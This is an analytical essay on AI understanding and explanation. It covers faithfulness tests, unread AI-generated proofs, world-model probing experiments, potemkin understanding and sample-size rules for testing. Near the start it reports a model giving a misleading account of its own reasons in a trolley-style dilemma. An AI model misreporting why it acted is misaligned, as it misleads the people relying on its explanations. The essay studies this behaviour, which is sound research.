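score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The average score was highest for predicting diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

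Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It drove on, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. It had spared the women both times, so an explanation that mentioned them would have helped the predictors get its second choice right.

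Mayne and colleagues also replaced models' explanations with ones from models in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still achieved about nine-tenths of the score, so most of what the predictors gained did not depend on the explaining model having access to its own workings.

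A good score does not prove that an explanation gives the real causes, either, just as a flagpole's shadow lets people predict the pole's height without explaining it. Even a predictor who knows exactly how a model tends to decide will sometimes be wrong if the model answers inconsistently. For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, such a predictor could have scored only 78%.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a more targeted test, in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. The results could also help train models to give more faithful accounts. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so one changed answer is weak evidence about what caused the original.

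### What an unfaithful account can still explain

The text about arteries explains the patient's swelling whether or not it describes what led to the chatbot's advice. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using models' accounts as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and she could check it against the patient. If the evidence holds up, it may explain the illness even if something else led the model to favor one diagnosis.

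Yet they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two recommendations are consistent only if we distinguish between the things the doctor might be acting on. If she treats this patient based on evidence she has checked, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful. But if an unfaithful explanation leads her to conclude that the model looks at the right evidence, and she relies on the model for the next patient, she has been misled. CK also needed to know the real causes so that she could contest the refusal of her phone contract.

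In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) want systems to answer the question "Why does this make sense?" as well as "How did the model arrive at this output?" In their example, a system recommends a change of dose and lists numerical scores for the patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function, but a practitioner wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. Their proposal, which draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, prioritizes plausibility in context over fidelity to the algorithm.

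Such an explanation could teach a nurse why doctors lower certain doses when a patient's kidneys are failing. But asking "Why does this make sense?" assumes that the recommendation does. If the system recommended the dose because someone had entered the wrong weight, a fluent clinical rationale would make the error harder to notice. Meske and colleagues also suggest that a loan officer could use these explanations with applicants. An applicant who wants to learn how lending works might benefit, but one who wants to challenge her rejection is in the same position as CK.

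### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Mathematicians can now be sure that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its models, some with Lean versions. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. A fast way to do something NP-hard would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

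The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost all of these proofs had apparently yet to be understood by any human. He quoted the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. At its centre was a bizarre new code, a way of writing information so that a few random checks can detect errors. To find out what the checks guaranteed, she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model, which combined claims from all over the paper.

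The proof shows that the conjecture is true, but it may not explain why. The difference is easier to see in a simpler case. A computer can add the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly, step by step, and get 5,050. But if we pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, we get 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The pairing shows why the total is 5,050, and also how to find the total for the numbers up to 1,000 (500 × 1,001 = 500,500).

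Moshkovitz wanted to know something similar about the new proof. Her complaint about the impossibility results is a why-question with a contrast: why does this approach work when earlier results seemed to rule it out? Checking that each line follows from the previous ones does not answer it. A defender of the ontic view could still say that the reason is somewhere in the text. On Nyrup and Robinson's view, the text had not explained the result to her, though it might do so later or in another form. According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), even experts found most of the papers hard to read, but one person asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of this proof and got one.

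Not all proofs with a large contribution from AI remain obscure. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or reach infinite values in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI contributed significantly to the proof, but Buckmaster could explain key ideas by phone to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), who then described the broad strategy in a few sentences. The strategy is to keep adding small, rapidly varying waves to a solution. The slower flow amplifies each wave until that wave takes over just before the blowup, when the next wave can begin. Other mathematicians can try this strategy on other equations. By November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) was listing new results in order of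 how "digested" they were, beginning with one that had a human-readable proof.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how programmers understand code will help with proofs, since proofs in Lean are in effect programs. The comparison suggests a practical test of whether someone understands a proof, which is whether they can change it to prove something else. People can use a program they don't understand but will struggle to adapt it, and a mathematician can likewise cite an obscure proof long before she can adapt it.

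### Someone who only needs the result

Suppose an engineer wants to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. She has spent months trying to beat the standard approximation. She then learns from the Unique Games result that improving on it is NP-hard, which gives her good reason to stop and helps explain why her attempts failed. The proof doesn't explain to her why the theorem is true, but she only has to know that it is true to use the theorem in this explanation.

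Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that answers can be separated so neatly from understanding. People who lack the relevant understanding often don't ask the question whose answer would help them most. The engineer's networks might all have some special structure that makes her problem easier than the general one. If so, she should not have stopped, and someone who understood the proof could have told her. Cohn also thinks that a solution is valuable mainly for the insight it provides, and that AI systems often produce solutions that are correct but cryptic and poorly motivated. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes a similar view from the late mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

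Some famous results have few users of this kind. Days before OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer either way would not radically change how people model the weather, since they already know from experience what their methods can do. Schneider (2026) adds in *Headlines and inside stories* that the equations stop describing a real fluid before anything becomes infinite. Most of the value of such a theorem has to come from what mathematicians learn from the proof.

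De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make intelligibility part of what a proof is. They point out that a mathematician who follows a proof has her own reasons to believe the theorem and doesn't have to trust anyone else. If she can only trust Lean, she lacks those reasons, which is a real loss. But on their definition, a text that nobody understands would become a proof once somebody understood it, even though the text hadn't changed. It seems better to say that the text was a proof all along and began to explain the theorem when somebody understood it.

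### An author who can explain the paper

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires a human author to explain each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason: AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and such authors may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Every submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear in it and explain the problem, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule affects many papers, as STOC lists 1,665 submissions.

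The rule does not imply that a proof by AI explains nothing. The committee still mainly evaluates the paper, and authors may use AI to write it. But the organisers want people to learn from each other at the meeting, so a correct paper is not enough if its author cannot discuss it. A video is an imperfect check, because an author could rehearse a script written by AI and viewers cannot ask follow-up questions. Even a few minutes of live questions would be better evidence that an author understands the paper, though they would be hard to arrange for so many submissions.

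### Skill without an explanation

Some AI systems are useful to scientists although they offer no explanation at all. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, but not why the protein takes that shape. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), argues that scientists can still gain a practical kind of understanding from such a system. On his account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a thing if and only if:

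- she has the skills to manipulate it, or parts of it, robustly and successfully to achieve her goals;
- she is responsible for having gained those skills, and so deserves praise for them.

Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Most people can see an X-ray without having worked at seeing, but a radiologist has learned to find a tumour in it through deliberate practice, and has some control over how she does it.

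This account excludes AlphaFold itself. Stuart accepts that current AI systems cannot be responsible for what they do, which he describes as the majority view in the philosophy of AI, though a controversial one. He also says AlphaFold is not aware of what a protein is. But a biochemist who has learned when to rely on its predictions, and how to use them to design a drug, can have pragmatic understanding of AlphaFold and, through it, of the proteins.

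Other philosophers, including Strevens, Kareem Khalifa and de Regt, hold in different ways that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Suppose someone asks the biochemist why a protein folded into one shape rather than another, and she can say only that AlphaFold predicted the shape and an experiment confirmed it. She has given a reason to believe that the protein has this shape but has not explained why it does. On this view, she does not understand why it folded that way, however skilled she is.

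Stuart can agree, because he treats explanatory understanding as a separate kind. He argues that it often requires some pragmatic understanding, since people who grasp an explanation must be able to use it, but not that skill is enough for understanding why. Still, the biochemist may well understand why her drug binds to the protein if she can see that it fits into a pocket in the predicted shape. The shape helps to explain the binding even if nobody can explain the shape. So whether AlphaFold has given her what she needs depends on whether she is asking why the drug binds or why the protein has that shape.

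The requirement that an achievement be praiseworthy is harder to defend. Stuart says that reading can be a praiseworthy achievement for someone learning to read but not for a working scientist, because professional science has higher standards. Suppose two biochemists can do exactly the same things with a protein, but one took ten years to learn them and the other took an afternoon. It is hard to say what the second one fails to understand. Stuart allows that easily acquired skill may be a "deviant kind" of pragmatic understanding, which suggests that effort affects how much credit people deserve, not whether they understand.

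Stuart brings in responsibility because without it, he says, calculators and telescopes might count as understanding things, since their abilities far exceed ours. But Wilkenfeld's requirement that someone be able to adapt a representation to new cases would exclude a telescope without any reference to praise. It might not exclude a future AI system that could answer every follow-up question about a protein, and Stuart would need a separate argument that such a system still understood nothing.

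Skill without an explanation is also more useful in some sciences than in others. The biochemist can compare AlphaFold's predictions with experiments, but a city engineer building storm drains for rainfall several decades from now cannot wait to find out whether a forecast was right. Schneider argues that the engineer needs an auditable chain of causes from the assumptions to the forecast, with links that scientists can test one at a time. Without such a chain, she could be skilled at using a model and still not know whether it will work in a climate that nobody has observed.

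## What do experiments show when the task is varied?

Researchers can test whether a model will work beyond familiar cases by keeping its subject the same and changing the task. They have done this with city streets, planetary orbits and literary terms, and have found systems that do very well on one task and badly on another. These results do not by themselves show that such a system understands its subject for one purpose but not for another, or that contextualism is true.

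### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The model received no rules or description of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers could also tell from its internal activity where the black and white discs were. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

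Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained similar models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The models chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by the models' routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others passed over each other on flyovers. The models also performed badly on detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

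Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found that the model trained on random journeys did contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of junctions, they could tell from the model's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they changed the model's internal record of the taxi's position, it could choose a turn that suited the new position, so the model also used this information.

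The model's errors came mostly from losing track of where it was. It stores thousands of junctions as overlapping patterns of activity, and late in a long journey the pattern for the right junction can become too weak to distinguish from the others. The model made an illegal turn in 8.5% of long test journeys and in 25.6% of journeys with forced detours. In the long journeys, removing the activity that interfered with the right pattern cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. When the researchers disabled a separate mechanism that points the taxi towards its destination, the turns remained legal but the model had great difficulty reaching distant places.

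So someone who wants to extract a map from the model has good evidence that it understands Manhattan's street layout, but a taxi firm that must deal with road closures has much less evidence that it understands how to get around Manhattan. The model is like the man whose brain encodes Newton's law but who often misapplies it. These results are for the model trained on random journeys and may not hold for those trained on shortest routes.

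### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore divides the force by four. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that could forecast orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law.

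Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It forecast the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the forces at the rest poorly.

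In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used software to search each of five samples for a simple formula that fitted the strengths of the forces the model predicted. The search produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on the distance to the sun. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, distances and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

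That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the simple method did not have to work these quantities out from an orbit. A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow nearly the same path around a massive sun, so a model can infer almost nothing about their masses from their positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the extra training. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. Missing information about mass therefore probably does not explain the failure.

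The researchers gave a smaller version of the test to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with numbers for ten of them, and had to supply the rest of the numbers. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models had been trained on a great deal of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

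The first experiment supports the claim "the model understands how planets move" for an astronomer who needs to know where a planet will be next month. It does not support the claim "the model understands gravity" for an engineer who needs to calculate the pull on a spacecraft.

### The same orbits with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to the training could make a transformer represent forces. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a model can't work out a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training data so the models would learn to handle small errors.

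They then varied how many past positions a model could use. In Newton's theory, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at the same speed. The last term adds the effect of gravity. In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration is 1 ÷ r², so at a distance of 2 it is 1/4. With a time step of 0.2, gravity moves the next position 0.2² × 1/4 = 0.01 closer to the sun. A model given only two positions has to estimate something like this pull, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

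Liu and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could recover the forces, or the shape of the ellipse, from each model's internal activity.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the forces (R²) | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Recovering the shape of the ellipse (R²) | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Long-range forecasts | Less accurate | More accurate |

Which model is better therefore depends on what it is needed for. The model with the longer memory is better for forecasting positions, because small errors disturb it less, and the other is better for recovering forces. This is a real counterpart to the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, though the model that represents the forces precisely had to learn something simpler than Newton's full law. Every orbit in the data was around a sun of the same mass, so neither model could learn how force depends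 on mass. Recovering the forces from a model's activity also doesn't prove that the model uses them.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that Vafa and colleagues' model had learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. He points out that people can predict where a ball will land without knowing any physics. But the clear evidence of ellipses comes from models he and his colleagues trained. In the original model they found a distorted map of space, so it remains unclear whether that model had learned even Kepler's laws.

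### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept would answer all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

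In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it did not.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 28% of the examples it was given. It also failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The paper reports the 28% classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing would score 1.

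Models that were good at writing examples of a concept were not always good at judging them, and vice versa. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct example for every psychological bias it had defined, but was wrong about 31% of the time when judging whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash misjudged only 18% of the examples but wrote none correctly. Claude's results give some support to the statement "Claude understands psychological biases" for a teacher who wants textbook examples, but a counsellor who wants to recognise biases in clients' writing should not rely on it.

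These comparisons use at most 11 written examples per model in psychology and nine in game theory. Experts might reasonably disagree about some of the Reddit posts, since the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose. Some writing tasks added conditions, such as not using any number twice, so a model could fail without misunderstanding the concept.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study didn't compare the models with people, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The objection is serious because a definition is a keystone only if people who can give it also understand the concept. If many students can define "slant rhyme" but can't recognise one, the models' failures are more ordinary than the term "potemkin" suggests. The post's author still expects that people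 would make fewer mistakes than the models did. The post also criticises the doubled error rates, but it wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

They had partly anticipated the objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and this improved its performance on other examples only slightly. They also tested whether each model's answers were consistent by having it write examples and non-examples of a concept and later classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which works through a problem step by step before answering, did so in under 2%. In a different test, o3-mini contradicted its own answers about a third of the time.

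Later results are also mixed. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models know a lot about software terms and notice when someone uses one in the wrong context, but often overlook missing parts of a definition and reject some correct definitions. Given these results, a programmer checking the wording of a report could say that a model understands the terms, but the editor of a glossary could not. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 and Claude, reports that reasoning makes models more robust on tasks about what other people believe. The 2025 failure rates therefore describe the models of that time, and some of the unevenness may disappear as models improve.

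### Does uneven performance support contextualism?

Suppose an observatory uses Liu and colleagues' model with the longer memory to forecast positions, and its staff say the model understands orbits. A physicist who needs precise forces says it doesn't. A contextualist can say both statements are true because the speakers have different purposes, but an invariantist can explain the same results in at least two ways.

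One interpretation is that the model has a narrow ability and does not understand orbits at all. This seems close to the view of Vafa and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Mullainathan says that researchers know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well, but need a way to test "whether it has understood well". Vafa adds that Newton's ideas, unlike Kepler's, could be applied to new tasks. If understanding always requires the ability to handle new tasks, the observatory's statement is false, however good the forecasts are.

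The other explanation is that the model understands only the shapes of orbits, not the forces that produce them. The observatory and the physicist are then talking about different things, and both can be right even if the condition for "understands" stays the same. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they trained a model further to report the whole board, it often reported a board with some discs wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On this explanation, the model understands which moves are legal but not the position on the board, whoever is speaking.

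All of these views are compatible with the scores, so the scores can't show which one is right. Contextualism is a claim about the word "understands", but the experiments measured only what the models could do. A runner may cover 100 metres in 11 seconds and be unable to finish a marathon, but this doesn't show that "can run" changes its meaning between the two races. Contextualism also doesn't depend on uneven performance. Even if a model were equally good at every task about orbits, it could meet the standard for understanding that applies in one conversation but not the standard that applies in another.

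Both invariantist explanations have problems. If understanding requires success on every task, almost nobody understands anything. Mancoridis and colleagues come close to this requirement, because on their definition, having the correct interpretation of a concept requires judging every relevant example correctly. A poet who misjudged one slant rhyme would therefore not understand slant rhyme. The smaller-target explanation is too lenient, because anyone can shrink the target until the system passes. By that method, LOOK-UP understands falling objects at the times in its table. To avoid this, an invariantist should name the smaller target first and then test the system on new cases.

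### Evidence that would separate these views

Vafa and colleagues' method could test whether a model understands the shapes of orbits or can only predict the next position. Researchers could train the model a little further on a few examples of another fact about the ellipse, such as the planet's greatest distance from the sun. If it then predicted this distance correctly for new orbits but still failed to predict forces, it would be reasonable to say it understood the shapes of orbits. If it failed at both, it would be more plausible that it can only predict the next position. Researchers could also simulate a passing star that suddenly changes a planet's speed. A model that continues ellipses should predict wrongly for a while, because most of the positions it uses come from before the change, while a model that works from the last two positions should adjust almost immediately.

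A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested, as the taxi model did. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar case. When someone in a story found a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she believed it contained chocolate. When the bag was transparent, the model often failed to account for her being able to see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues found that models made many fewer errors of this kind when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets someone see. Those errors came from missing knowledge about bags, so they are weak evidence that the models cannot represent what people believe.

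None of these tests would show whether "understands" depends on context. For that, researchers need to study speakers, for example by asking the observatory's staff what they meant. If the staff answer "only that it knows where the planets will be", they had a smaller target in mind. If they take the statement back, they seem to accept the physicist's standard as their own. If they say they meant the same target as the physicist and both statements are true, that would be some evidence for contextualism.

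Researchers could also remove uneven performance from the experiment with the café owner and the litigator by describing a system that correctly answers 85% of questions about each aspect of orbits, including forces. If people still accepted "it understands orbits" for one purpose and rejected it for another, a smaller target could not explain the difference, because the system would be equally good at every part of the subject.

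## How should a claim of understanding or explanation be worded so that it can be tested?

The observatory's staff could have avoided most of their dispute with the physicist by saying from the start what they meant. "The model understands orbits" doesn't specify which model, what it understands about orbits, or how accurate it has to be. Without these details, no experiment can refute the claim, because its defenders can always reply that the experiment tested something else.

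### Five steps and four kinds of system

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for evaluating the claim that a system S understands a target T:

1. Specify S.
2. Specify T.
3. Choose an account of understanding. If it is model-based, say which internal properties matter, and if it is ability-based, which performances. Add any requirement about causal history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence suits this account and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow S or T.
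5. State whether S understands T.

Someone who has tested a model only on English contracts should either test it on other kinds or stop claiming that it understands contracts in general.

For specifying S, Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, each with a human counterpart.

| Level | What S is | AI example | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A general technique or type of model | Language models as a class | Human beings as a species |
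| Trained | One model after training, with nothing added | GPT-3.5 | Graduates of a language school |
| Embedded | A trained model with help, such as tools or a person's instructions | GPT-4 with someone guiding it step by step | Graduates with pencil and paper |
| Distributed | A model and its helpers as a single unit | GPT-4 and its guide together | The scientific community |

An embedded system and a distributed one can have the same parts. If a person guides GPT-4 through a logic problem and corrects every mistake, the pair may understand the problem even though GPT-4 doesn't. Products that send each question to one of several models make it harder to distinguish the model from the product. A buyer who can't tell which model answered has to test the whole product.

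The level can greatly change the result. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of a law firm that tests a research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses in employment contracts. Of the system's 200 draft memos, 38 have a serious defect, such as a missing authority, but only one still does after a lawyer reviews them. The system alone therefore produces a sound memo 81% of the time, and the system and the lawyer together do so 99.5% of the time. A vendor who quotes 99.5% for "the system" is describing the wrong S.

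Chen and colleagues say that the most useful account of understanding depends on people's goals, but their five steps don't include writing the goal down. A testable claim should state it, along with some other things that the steps leave implicit:

- the purpose, since it determines which cases matter and how much harm a mistake would do;
- the pass mark, since otherwise people can agree on a score and still disagree about whether it is good enough;
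- the alternatives that the test must rule out, meaning other ways in which a system could have got a good score;
- for a claim about explanation, the audience, which is also where Nyrup and Robinson's four questions begin.

People easily forget that a good result can have more than one explanation. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. Reynolds points out that the model may be good at legal reasoning in general, only at questions that come with the texts, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Asking more questions of the same sort won't show which of these is true. The tester needs questions on which the model's results would differ depending on which is true, such as ones where it has to find the current law for itself.

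### A definition with a pass mark

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding in a way that includes a pass mark. They start with a scope, which is a set of questions together with the probability of each being asked. A scoring rule gives every answer a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if and only if:

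- its average score over the scope is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is no higher than a very small limit, for example 0.001.

The condition on ridiculous answers is needed because a good average can hide absurd mistakes. Someone who adds correctly nineteen times out of twenty, but the other time says that 7 + 5 is a million, has an average of 0.95, yet few people would say that he understands addition. The condition allows ordinary wrong answers and "I don't know". The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It deserves little or no credit when the question is 1 + 1, but a high score when the question is whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

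The purpose can affect both the scope and the two numbers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that we judge a tenth-grader's understanding of arithmetic differently from a Fields Medal winner's, and they express this as a difference in the questions. The probabilities can also reflect importance, so that a rare question about a dangerous drug counts for more than a common one about vitamins.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer this as a definition of understanding as well as a test for it, because they hold that a concept has no meaning beyond its observable consequences. On their definition, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects if the scope contained only the times in its table. They reply that the scopes people care about are never that small and also include natural rephrasings of a question. Someone who agrees with Searle can reject the definition but still use the two conditions to find out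 how reliable a system is. In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models did not understand any non-trivial subject. That conclusion applied to the models of the time, so newer models have to be tested again.

### How many questions are enough?

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the tester has to draw a random sample. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. If n is the number of questions, the chance that the sample average exceeds the true average by a margin m or more is at most

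e^(−2 × n × m²)

To keep this chance to 5% with a margin of 0.05, the tester needs

n = ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.005 = 600

A system that averages 0.75 on 600 random questions has passed a mark of 0.70 with 95% confidence. If its true average were below 0.70, it would score this high at most one time in twenty. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a more precise bound that requires fewer questions when scores are close to 0 or 1. For a system that averages 0.90, about 275 questions would be enough for the same 0.05 margin.

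Rare mistakes take more questions to detect. If a system gives a ridiculous answer with probability r, the chance that it gives none in n questions is (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if 3,000 random questions produce no ridiculous answer, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A test that allowed one ridiculous answer would need about 4,750 questions to support the same claim.

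Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how people will use the system. At exactly that rate, a system that answers 1,000 questions a day has a 63% chance of giving at least one ridiculous answer each day. Testing a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that having a person assess an answer costs $5 to $50. At $10 each, assessing 3,000 answers costs $30,000, and the developer has to pay again for each new version.

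These figures assume that the tester draws the questions independently from the stated scope, that the system doesn't change during the test and that the scoring is correct. Ten questions about each of 60 contracts are less informative than one question about each of 600, because a system that misreads a contract may get all ten questions about it wrong. The results also don't show how the system would do on questions outside the scope. Leyton-Brown and Shoham warn that people can leave out questions whose answers seem too obvious to ask about.

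### Can explanations replace some of the questions?

Teachers often ask students to explain an answer because a good explanation suggests that the student could answer similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this idea to shorten the test for understanding. They define an explanation as an exact procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a named table in which the system looked up the answer, so convincing prose does not count.

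Suppose half of the questions in the scope are about multiplication and half are about literature, and the system shows a correct procedure for multiplying. The tester can then treat multiplication as settled and ask only about literature. An error of 0.10 in the literature average shifts the overall average by only 0.05, so 150 questions are enough where 600 would otherwise be needed. The overall rate of ridiculous answers is below 0.1% if the rate for literature is below 0.2%, so checking that rate takes 1,500 questions instead of 3,000.

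Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that this saving depends on two assumptions, that the system used the procedure it gave and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. These assumptions have often been false for language models. In the experiments on potemkin understanding, models that defined a concept correctly then misapplied it. The assumptions are more reasonable when the system runs a program to get its answers, because the tester can inspect the program and check that the system calls it. Otherwise, an explanation is useful for choosing further questions, but the tester still needs to ask them.

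### What should the questions be about?

A large random sample is of little use if it contains the wrong kinds of question. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes three kinds for testing whether someone understands a phenomenon. What-questions ask for information, why-questions ask for an explanation, and what-if questions ask how things would differ in other circumstances. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a tester might ask what the period is (the time one bounce takes), why it has that value, and what would happen to it if the spring were four times as stiff (it would halve). A harder what-if question is what would happen if the spring broke, because the usual formula would no longer apply.

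Like Leyton-Brown and Shoham, Barman and colleagues hold that understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Their approach has the advantage of separating abilities that an average combines. Suppose a test has 60% what-questions, 20% why-questions and 20% what-if questions, and a system scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on them. Its average is 0.57 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.77, which is above a pass mark of 0.70 although the system is very poor at predicting what would happen if something changed. Barman and colleagues would still count this as understanding, but at a low level. They allow the pass mark to vary with the context and admit that experts may disagree on where to set it. Middlebrooks reports in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that one of them, Henk de Regt, was still exploring a common measure for people and machines in November 2025.

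Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

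Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers. A score can also depend on a skill the test isn't meant to measure. If a model has to give its answers in an unusual format, a low score may mean only that it is bad at the format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately.

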